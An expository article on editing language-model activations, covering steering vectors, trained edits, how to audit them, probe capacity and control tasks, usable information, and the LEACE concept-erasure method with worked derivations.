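# Expressiveness and Auditability in Edits to a Model's Internal Activations

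## Edits to internal activations and what it means to check them

Activation editing changes the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it runs, without changing its trained weights. Researchers use it to alter how a language model behaves, to remove a piece of information from the model's internal state, and to test whether they understand how the model reaches its answers. Some edits add the same list of numbers every time. Others use a second neural network, which takes the model's internal state as input and outputs a replacement. This second kind of edit can make changes that a fixed list of numbers cannot, but it leaves more to check, including whether a better result came from the model or from the second network. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, don't yet know how much the extra flexibility helps or how much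 more checking it requires.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation, or state, is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) runs most of its experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers each.

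A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result back, so that the state at any depth is a running sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the incoming state, and $h'_\ell$ is the state after attention has added its output. The attention module (Attn) mostly moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position of $h'_\ell$ separately. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. The running sum is called the residual stream, and the view of it as a communication channel between layers goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Whatever a layer adds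 stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

When a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream at layer 10, it is summed with the network's own contributions, and every later layer receives the total. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weight matrices to match would give a model that behaves exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, each of which may combine all 2,304 coordinates.

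### What an edit is, and what people use it for

*ReFT* (2024) introduced a family of trained edits for adapting language models. It defines an intervention by a function from activations to activations, a set of token positions, and a layer. At that layer, the function's output $\Phi(h)$ replaces the original activation $h$ at each chosen position, and the later layers run as usual on the altered state. The edit is the function $\Phi$, and the displacement is the edited activation minus the original one, $\Phi(h) - h$. On any one input at any one position, even a complicated edit is equivalent to adding one vector.

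People edit internal activations for three purposes. The first is removal, or concept erasure, which aims to make some property, such as the gender of the person described, impossible to recover from the state. The simplest version subtracts the component of the state $h$ along a unit vector $v$, leaving $h - (v^\top h)v$.

Researchers use steering, by contrast, to change a model's behaviour, such as making it refuse more often or answer in French, and they judge the edit by what the model writes. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists the two uses separately, with steering at run time under direct control and erasure under the suppression of unsafe or private content.

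Edits also serve to test explanations. Suppose someone believes that a model adding three numbers first computes the sum of the first two and holds it in a certain part of the state. They run the model on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, copy that part of the state from the second run into the first, and predict the answer 12, which is 9 + 3. Neither run gives 12 by itself. The name for this is an interchange intervention. When the relevant part is a subspace (a set of directions) and not a group of coordinates, the edit becomes

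$$b + R^\top(Rs - Rb)$$

where $b$ is the state in the run under study, $s$ the state in the other run, and the rows of the matrix $R$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace. The edit takes out what $b$ had along those directions and puts in what $s$ had.

A steering edit is generally better the more reliably it produces the output its maker wants. But if an edit meant to test an explanation would produce the predicted answer whether or not the explanation held, the test is uninformative. The same formula can still be easily adapted from one purpose to the other. LoReFT, the main method in *ReFT*, takes the interchange formula and replaces the second run's contribution with a trained function of the current state, $Wh + b$, where $b$ is here a vector of trained offsets.

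### Function classes, from a fixed shift to a trained network

A function class is the set of functions from which someone may choose an edit. The smallest in common use is the fixed shift, $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. It adds the same vector to every activation $h$, regardless of its value. The usual way to compute $v$ is to average the activations over prompts showing the behaviour to suppress, average them over prompts showing the behaviour to elicit, and subtract the first average from the second. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes this recipe as a starting point for its own method.

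An affine map multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a vector, so the push can depend on the state in a linear way. Erasing a direction belongs here, and so does LoReFT, which uses

$$h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The rows of $R$ pick out a few directions, $Wh + b$ computes new values along them, and the rest of the state is unchanged. The rank is the number of directions. *ReFT* trains $R$, $W$ and $b$, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats the rank-4 version as a competitive baseline.

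A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, each with its own strength. An edit can then raise, lower or delete a single strength. If the edit sets that strength to a chosen value and changes nothing else, we know in advance the direction in which the activation will move, but the distance depends on the strength before the edit.

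Kernel methods compare a state with stored examples using a kernel, a function that scores how similar two activations are. Abdullaev and colleagues score a state by its average similarity to stored activations of the wanted behaviour, minus its average similarity to stored activations of the unwanted one, and then move the state in the direction in which the score rises fastest. With a Gaussian kernel, whose similarity fades smoothly with distance, each wanted example pulls the state towards itself and each unwanted example pushes it away, weighted by similarity. With a plain dot product as the kernel, these pulls and pushes add up to the difference of the two averages, and the method reduces to the fixed shift. If the wanted activations form two separate clusters with the unwanted ones in between, the average of the wanted activations lies between the clusters. No single shift, whatever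 its strength, can then move each state to its nearest cluster, but a kernel update can. In practice the method usually takes one step of preset length, so the length of the displacement is known beforehand but the direction is not.

The most expressive edits use trained neural networks. One form adds a network's output to the state, $h + f(h)$. Another, K-Steer, trains a nonlinear classifier to recognise attributes in activations and moves the state along the classifier's gradient. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) describes this method. *MetaSteer* (2026) learns an intervention that depends on the context. With these methods, both the direction and the size of the edit can change from one input to the next.

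For activations of 2,304 numbers, the sizes work out like this:

| Edit | Numbers that define it | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shift | 2,304 | The same for every input |
| Rank-4 affine edit (LoReFT) | 18,436 | A linear rule, confined to 4 directions |
| Setting one feature in a dictionary of 16,384 | About 75.5 million, nearly all in the dictionary | Known direction, varying length |
| One kernel step with 1,000 stored activations | About 2.3 million, stored and not trained | Varying direction, preset length |
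| Residual network with 512 hidden units | About 2.4 million | Direction and length both vary |

The second row counts two matrices of 4 × 2,304 and four offsets. The last row counts the weights into and out of the hidden units, plus their offsets. Billa trained a network of this shape to measure what information a state holds, not to steer the model. Such a network has roughly a thousand times as many parameters as the shift, and all of them are free to adapt to the goal of the edit. The dictionary has 75 million numbers, but the autoencoder learned them to reconstruct activations, and the person making the edit chooses only a feature and a value.

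Parameter count alone is a poor measure of flexibility. An affine map with no limit on its rank would need 5.3 million numbers here, more than twice the network's total, yet its displacement would still change at the same rate everywhere in the space. The table is ordered roughly by the kinds of function each class contains. Every fixed shift is also an affine map, but a change to a dictionary feature is not a special case of a kernel step.

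### What an audit of an edit has to establish

In interpretability, auditing a study means checking its claims as well as its headline number. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want reviewers to trace each claim back to the assumptions and experiments it depends on. Auditing an edit means answering three questions.

An auditor would like to list the displacement, which is what the edit adds to the state, for every input. For a fixed shift, the list has one entry. An affine edit has a rule short enough to analyse, and one can prove that its displacement stays within a few directions. With a kernel or a network, anyone can record the displacement on the inputs they try, but the record does not determine what the edit will add on the next one. Even simple edits need measuring. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that using a direction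 of length one does not fix how much an erasure removes, because the erasure removes whatever component the state has along that direction. If a state has a component of 0.5 along one direction and 20 along another, erasing the second is an edit forty times as large. A comparison between the two may then reflect the size of the edits rather than what the directions mean, so the paper reports the realised size of every edit.

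What can still be read from the state, and by which class of reader? The usual reader is a probe, a classifier that someone trains to predict a property from activations. A linear probe finds only what the network encodes linearly, as Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, note, so its failure after an erasure leaves open whether a nonlinear probe would succeed. A claim that information is gone therefore means little until it names the readers it covers. (Very flexible probes bring the opposite trouble, since they can learn a task by themselves.)

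When an edit changes a model's output, the effect may come from the network or from the edit itself. For example, a trained edit that makes a model answer questions about capital cities in French might activate the model's existing mechanism for writing French. Or it might identify the country from the model's activations and insert the French name of its capital, leaving the model little to do but output it. The answers would be the same in both cases. A fixed shift cannot select the capital's name in this way, because it adds the same vector for Peru and for Norway, but it can still force an answer through a process the model never uses without the edit.

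Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built a test for this last question. They trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current position after each, then changed the internal record of one position while leaving the visible text alone. The rules of the task determine what should happen if the edit really changes the position. The model should apply the next move to the new position, and if a different next move is swapped in, the answer should change to match. If the edit only pushes the model towards one answer, the answer would not change to match the new move.

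A good behavioural score is not enough to settle any of the three questions. It measures how often the output came out as desired, and two edits can score equally well with very different displacements. A model can also stop mentioning a property that its internal state still carries. Nor does the score identify the source of the effect. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) lists several causes that could produce the same change in behaviour: the intended concept, a direction that disrupts the model broadly, an artefact of how the vector was built, or a tendency to oppose the user. The last is a concern for vectors meant to stop a model from flattering people, because a model that contradicts everyone would also score well.

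Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*: "Validation is not identification." Researchers can know what changed under an intervention without knowing why that change singles out a particular mechanism. Inferring the mechanism requires assumptions that depend on the method. Researchers who copy activations between runs assume that the copy does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. Those who edit dictionary features assume that the dictionary matches the units the model itself uses. Lin and Liu recommend that researchers state their assumptions and stress-test at least one.

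### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of the appeal of simple edits comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. Adding the direction strengthens the concept, subtracting it weakens the concept, and the projection of a state onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. In the classic example from word vectors, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". The strong version of the hypothesis applies to all the features a network uses, while the weak version applies only to some.

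If the hypothesis holds for a given concept, the same vector can be used to detect the concept, strengthen or weaken it, or project it out. An auditor can then inspect the whole edit as a single list of numbers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the hypothesis the basis for steering vectors.

But a simple edit is not necessarily correct. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) object that researchers often invoke the hypothesis as a slogan to justify linear tools, citing support from other layers, models or features. The weak version of the hypothesis is almost impossible to refute, since any counterexample can count as one of the features it never covered, and researchers have reported several features that are not linear. Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature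 and data for each claim. They also want researchers to say whether they are claiming that a linear reader can recover the feature or that the network uses it to produce its output, since a feature can be recoverable without being used.

A direction can work and still capture only part of how a model represents a concept. Barez and colleagues use refusal as an example. Finding a direction that makes a model refuse, or stop refusing, does not show that the direction is the model's entire representation of refusal. Other layers and components may also represent it, in forms that no single vector captures.

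## Probe capacity and control tasks

If a single direction captures only part of how a model represents a concept, a more flexible probe might find the rest. But it might also learn the concept on its own from its training labels, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Researchers studying how neural networks handle language debated this problem in 2019 and 2020 for functions that read activations without changing them.

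### How a control task works

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes a vector for each word based on its context. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from its vector with about 97% accuracy, choosing among 45 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb. ELMo's vectors might encode parts of speech, or the probes might have learned which tag each word usually has.

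To tell these apart, they built a control task. They assigned one tag at random to each distinct word in the corpus, in roughly the proportions of the real tags, and used it for every occurrence of that word. If "dog" was assigned "adverb", it was an adverb in every sentence. They then trained a new probe of the same design on the same vectors, with the random tags as labels. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. For words missing from the training data, the probe can only guess.

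The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, the results in per cent were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

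The large hidden layer raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The real task uses almost none of the extra capacity. A reader who saw only the 97.3% accuracy on the real tags would not know that the same probe can memorise almost any tag assigned to a word. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely lowers accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it didn't help the MLP, whose selectivity went from 4.5 to 4.1.

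Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, and that this alone helps with tagging.

Low selectivity does not prove a probe is wrong. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP reached 92.3% accuracy with a selectivity of −0.7, while a bilinear probe (roughly the linear probe's counterpart for pairs of words) reached 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6. The bilinear probe may be unable to extract some of the syntax in ELMo, and Hewitt and Liang accept that one might want an MLP for this task, tuned to be as selective as possible.

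### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, thought that restricting the probe was a mistake. If the goal is to find out how much a representation $R$ reveals about a property $T$, the natural measure is mutual information:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains for an ideal reader of the representation. Nobody has the ideal reader, so a probe $q$ stands in for it. The probe's average loss on the task, $H_q(T \mid R)$, can never fall below $H(T \mid R)$, and therefore

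$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Every probe gives a lower bound, and a better probe gives a tighter one, so one should use the best-performing probe available, however complex. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer.

The argument then takes a stranger turn. Suppose that no two words in context ever get exactly the same vector, which is a safe assumption when vectors are lists of real numbers. Then someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence $S$ from the vectors that BERT, another language model, computes for it. Processing data cannot add information about anything else, a result called the data-processing inequality. Applying it once to the step from sentence to vectors and once to the step back gives

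$$I(T;S) \geq I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \geq I(T;S)$$

so the two quantities are equal. BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw text does, and so do the vectors of any other network that keeps different sentences apart, trained or untrained. A perfect probe would return the same number for all of them. It would measure how far a sentence determines its tags, which is a fact about English.

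Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, and it undercuts every kind of probing, including their own. They concede that a restricted probe can measure only ease of extraction, meaning how easily something downstream could access the information. They knew of hardly any attempts to define ease of extraction.

Their experiments ran into the same issue. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word type one fixed vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. Since the word can in principle be recovered from BERT's vector, that vector must contain at least as much information about part of speech as fastText's. But their estimate for BERT was lower in six of the eleven languages, even though they kept the best of 50 MLP probes each time. In Turkish, the gap was 4.2% of the total uncertainty. With finite training data, the estimate depends on how easily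 a probe can extract the information, even when the method is meant to ignore this.

They also objected to control tasks. A lookup table solves a control task best, so choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, even though much of knowing a language is remembering words. They preferred to keep the labels and degrade the representation, for instance by replacing BERT's vector with a fixed one for each word. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argued that this choice mattered less than it seemed, because controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent if the control is randomised.

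### Making ease of extraction precise

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure in bits how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. In their setup, two people have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. A shared probe helps, because a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes only $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. The receiver also needs the probe, so the bits used to send it count towards the total, called the description length. A probe that has memorised thousands of arbitrary tags takes many bits to send.

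One version, the online code, charges for the probe without ever sending its weights. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels with no help. Both sides train a probe on those, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. Then they retrain on everything sent so far, and continue with blocks that roughly double in size. With $K$ possible labels, blocks $B_1$ to $B_S$, and a probe $q_{j-1}$ trained on every block before $B_j$, the total is

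$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{(x,y) \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y \mid x)}$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block.

If the activations $x$ make the labels $y$ easy to predict, the probe predicts well after training on a small block, and the remaining labels take few bits to encode. If the probe needs many examples, the labels in the early blocks take many bits.

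On ELMo's first layer, a large MLP had fairly similar accuracies on real and random tags, 97.5% and 91.9%. The online code was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, compared with about 5,100 for sending the labels without a probe. Accuracy and description length differ more sharply at the embedding layer, where ELMo has not yet combined a word with its context. There the MLP was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags still needed a longer code (302 kilobits against 173). Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

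Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, object that a code for the probe's weights depends on a prior, an assumption about which weights are likely, and that a suitable prior can make almost any probe look simple. They instead measure accuracy and complexity separately. They train many probes of different sizes on one representation and keep each probe that no other beats on both measures. These probes trace a curve, the Pareto frontier, and the area under it is the representation's score. The paper measures complexity by the rank or a norm of the weight matrix, or by how accurately a probe can fit its training data with shuffled labels.

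The curves show a problem with preferring simple probes. For the simplest probes, the best representation for part-of-speech tagging is a one-hot code, which only identifies the word. A dictionary lookup gets 86% of English tags right, so a probe can score well without using context. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot codes and fastText beat BERT at every level of probe complexity. Taken literally, this would mean that BERT's representations contain less information about parts of speech than one-hot codes do. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the choice of task. When they switched to recovering the whole grammatical tree of a sentence, BERT scored 0.57 in English and fastText scored 0.40. The gaps were similar in Basque and Finnish and small in Turkish, while fastText scored slightly higher than BERT in Marathi.

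The definition that settles the dispute most cleanly comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start from a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of functions that a reader may use to turn an observation into a prediction. A reader must always have the option of ignoring the observation. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ be the lowest average loss that any function in the family can reach when predicting $Y$ from $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ the lowest it can reach with no observation at all. The usable information from $X$ to $Y$ is the difference:

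$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

When $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. When $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictors of a numerical $Y$, with errors of fixed variance, it is the $R^2$ of linear regression multiplied by the variance of $Y$. The unrestricted probes in the information-theoretic objection and the linear probes ordinarily used in practice therefore estimate the same quantity under different choices of $\mathcal{V}$, and neither estimate is the true one.

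Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a probe must predict whether they agree. The activation determines the answer, so the mutual information is one bit. But the best linear probe has the same average loss as a constant fifty-fifty guess, so its usable information is zero. A probe with a small hidden layer can recover the whole bit. If a later layer multiplies the two coordinates and stores the product in a third, the linear probe can read the answer too, although the mutual information is still one bit. Usable information therefore violates the data-processing inequality, and Xu and colleagues regard this as a virtue. Their example is an encrypted message, which fully determines the sender's plans but is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026)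 applies the same definition to neural representations, where a property encoded in a highly nonlinear form can have high mutual information but little usable information for a simple probe.

Larger families also need more data. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, an estimate from $N$ examples is off by no more than

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

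where $B$ limits the size of the log-probabilities and $\mathfrak{R}_N$, the Rademacher complexity, reflects how well the family can fit random noise. A control task measures something closely related, except that it randomises by word instead of by example. So even someone who rejects selectivity as a way to choose probes has a reason to care about how much a probe can memorise.

### When the representation helps with the control task

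Selectivity rests on the assumption that a control task has nothing to do with the representation, so that success on it belongs to the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Besides linear and MLP probes, they used a third kind. They trained 200 vectors, placed them in front of the input, and let the model itself give the answer as its next token. The accuracies in per cent were:

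| Probe | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Every probe was worse at memorising random tags without a trained network. If the assumption held, the two columns for random tags would match. A trained network evidently makes words easier to tell apart, which helps with any task defined on words, even a meaningless one.

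The effect can also run the other way. Hewitt and Liang tested a version of ELMo with trained word embeddings and untrained layers above them. A linear probe on this version scored about 76% on the random tags, compared with 71% on ELMo's trained first layer. Random layers may do little harm when the embeddings beneath them are good, whereas Li and colleagues reset the whole network and trained each probe for only one pass through the data. Either way, selectivity is a safe guide for comparing probes on one representation but a much weaker one for comparing representations.

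The prompting probe is the most instructive of the three for understanding edits. It has the worst selectivity, at 19.8 points against 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. But it does best on the other standard check, performance on an untrained model, because there it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%) on the real tags. Li and colleagues suggest that the trained vectors act from inside the network, changing its later activations and steering it towards the task. That would effectively make this probe an edit. It can memorise three quarters of the random tags, but only when the network is trained, so this result depends on both the vectors and the network.

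### Linear and nonlinear probes in current models

Most of the evidence above comes from models that are very small by present standards. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) repeated the comparison on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Linear probes recovered a word's inflection (for example, whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense) at almost every layer, with accuracies of 0.9 to 1.0 in English and selectivities of 0.4 to 0.6 across models and languages. For the lexeme, the dictionary word behind a form such as "walked", MLP probes were a little more accurate than linear ones but less selective, and selectivity was close to zero throughout. Li and Subramani attributed part of the MLP probes' higher accuracy to memorisation.

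The near-zero figure for lexemes deserves some caution, because a word's form almost always determines its lexeme. The real task is therefore a lookup from forms to labels, much like the control task, and selectivity would be low even if the model represented lexemes perfectly. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports similar problems with probes tracked over a model's training. For the length and depth of grammatical dependencies, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint, because memorising by word was easier than predicting the true values. For tasks on short word sequences, no test sequence had occurred in training, so the control score was negative and selectivity was higher than the real probe's score.

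A better control targets the shortcut a probe is likely to take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a state from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer when a researcher copies it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average margin was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

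The choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe often makes little difference. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), nonlinear probes were more accurate overall, but they ranked the models in the same order as linear probes, and their accuracy rose and fell across layers in the same way. At one transformer layer in *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe scored 0.961 and an MLP 0.969. For models with a different training target, the linear probe scored only 0.560, and the MLP scored slightly lower.

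Probe capacity mattered more in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, where Nadaf (2026) steered six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards twelve simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym. To read the models' intermediate states, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies a model's own output layer to them and needs no training. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the lens could not find the right answer at any layer. An MLP probe found it in five of those ten. The probe also seemed to succeed in six cases on a task about the colours of objects, with the right colour among its top ten guesses more than 82% of the time, but a control task showed that it was relying on how common each colour was. No decoder that Nadaf tried found the answer in the other five combinations, though another decoder might.

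In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues give advice consistent with these findings. They recommend using simple probes by default, checking them with control tasks, random representations and description length, and taking extra care whenever an MLP succeeds where a linear probe fails.

### From readers to edits

A claim that a layer contains a property should specify a class of probes, as should a claim that an edit has removed one. In the example with two coordinates, an edit designed to stop linear probes changes nothing, because they already do no better than guessing, while an MLP can still recover the answer perfectly. For this reason, guardedness, the condition that affine erasure can provably satisfy, is always defined for a stated class. Validation probes, which researchers use to check an edit afterwards, can likewise detect only what their own class can extract.

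An edit can also make a property easier to read. For example, the trained edit that inserts the French name of a capital adds no information in the ordinary sense, because the country already determines the capital, but it may supply the entire answer to later layers that could not have retrieved the name. Mutual information cannot show whether the edit or the later layers retrieved it. Usable information, measured before and after the edit for a suitable class of readers, can at least detect that the answer became easier to read. Another test is to train the same class of edit towards arbitrary answers and measure how often it succeeds, as the CausalGym benchmark does for distributed alignment search. The GPT-2 results suggest that this score would depend on the network as well as the edit.

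How the rest of the network uses the edited activations matters most for an edit. The rest of the network is one fixed function, usually nonlinear, and it need not resemble any probe. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in producing the output. If an edit hides a property from every linear probe but leaves the model's behavior unchanged, the later layers may be using the property nonlinearly, or they may never have used it.

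## Affine erasure and the guarantee it carries

An edit has removed a property, as far as some class of readers is concerned, when no reader in the class does better than someone who never sees the activation. Guardedness is the name for this condition. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, defined it in terms of the usable information of Xu and colleagues. An edit $r$ guards a property $Z$ against a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$ if

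$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(r(X) \to Z) < \varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. When the left side is zero, the best predictor in the family has the same loss as a constant guess, such as always giving a probability of 30% to a property that 30% of examples have.

For most families of readers, one can test guardedness only by training many probes and checking that they all fail. Affine readers, which compute $Ax + b$ from an activation $x$, are an exception. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that affine readers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. This holds for every convex loss, including cross-entropy and squared error. An auditor can therefore rule out every affine probe by comparing the class means.

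### Why the class means decide it

Suppose that all classes have the same mean $\mu$, and take any affine reader. With a convex loss, replacing a set of varied predictions by their average can't increase the average loss (Jensen's inequality). Do this within each class. The average prediction in any class is $A\mu + b$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[L(AX + b,\, Z)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[L(A\mu + b,\, Z)]$$

The right side is the loss of a constant reader, one that has the same output for every activation. Every affine reader therefore has a loss at least as high as that of some constant reader.

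For the other direction, suppose that the constant guess is the best affine reader under cross-entropy. It gives each class $j$ a probability equal to the class's frequency $p_j$. Since it is already optimal, a small change to the weights can't lower the loss, and the gradient with respect to the weights must be zero. For class $j$ that gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_j - \mathbb{1}[Z=j])\,X\big] = p_j\big(\mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=j]\big)$$

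and it is zero only if the mean of class $j$ equals the overall mean.

The class means are equal exactly when every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with every class label. Let $\Sigma_{XZ}$ be the matrix of these covariances. An affine edit $Px + c$ guards the property exactly when $P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. The columns of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ span the directions in which the class means differ, and with $k$ classes at most $k-1$ of these directions are linearly independent. The theorem's only restriction on $P$ is that it must send these directions to zero.

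### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Many edits meet this condition, including one that replaces every activation by zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the affine edit that meets it while moving the activations as little as possible. It subtracts the overall mean $\mu$ from an activation and then whitens it, which means multiplying by a matrix $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$ so that the data have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. It finds the component of the whitened activation along the directions in which the whitened class means differ, converts that component back to the original coordinates, and subtracts it:

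$$r(x) = x - W^{-1}\,\Pi\,W(x - \mu)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the perpendicular projection onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. (If the activations don't vary in some direction, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.)

A small example has activations with two coordinates and two equally likely classes. The class means are $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, and the total covariance is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

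The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so the obvious erasure sets $x_1$ to zero. LEACE does something else. Take the activation $(1, 1)$. Whitening moves it to about $(0.58, 0.58)$ and turns the direction between the class means from $(1, 0)$ to about $(0.97, -0.26)$. The whitened activation has a component of 0.41 along that direction. Converted back, this component is $(0.5, 0)$, and subtracting it leaves $(0.5, 1)$. The same calculation for a general activation gives

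$$(x_1, x_2) \;\mapsto\; (x_2/2,\; x_2)$$

The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so an edit can use it freely. It is also correlated with the first, and the best linear estimate of $x_1$ from $x_2$ is $x_2/2$. LEACE replaces $x_1$ with this estimate. The mean squared change is $2 - 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.5$, compared with 2 for setting $x_1$ to zero.

The general proof that no affine edit does better uses the same idea. Each coordinate of the edited activation must be a linear function of the original activation that is uncorrelated with the labels. These functions form a subspace, and the one closest to the original coordinate is that coordinate's perpendicular projection onto the subspace, where "perpendicular" means "uncorrelated". Whitening the activations makes this the ordinary meaning of perpendicular. Because each coordinate is as close to the original as possible,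 so is any weighted combination of them. The same edit therefore minimises the mean squared change under every norm that comes from an inner product, including the norm that weights all directions equally and the one that measures change relative to the spread of the data.

The edit is the smallest only among those that don't use the label of the activation they change. If the label is known, an edit can subtract the difference between the class means directly, a change of only 1 in the example. Belrose and colleagues call this version Oracle LEACE.

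The displacement is easy to audit. With two classes, it is always parallel to the line joining the class means, and its signed length is an affine function of the activation. For Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, the whole edit consists of 4,609 numbers: a direction vector, plus a second vector and an offset that determine the length.

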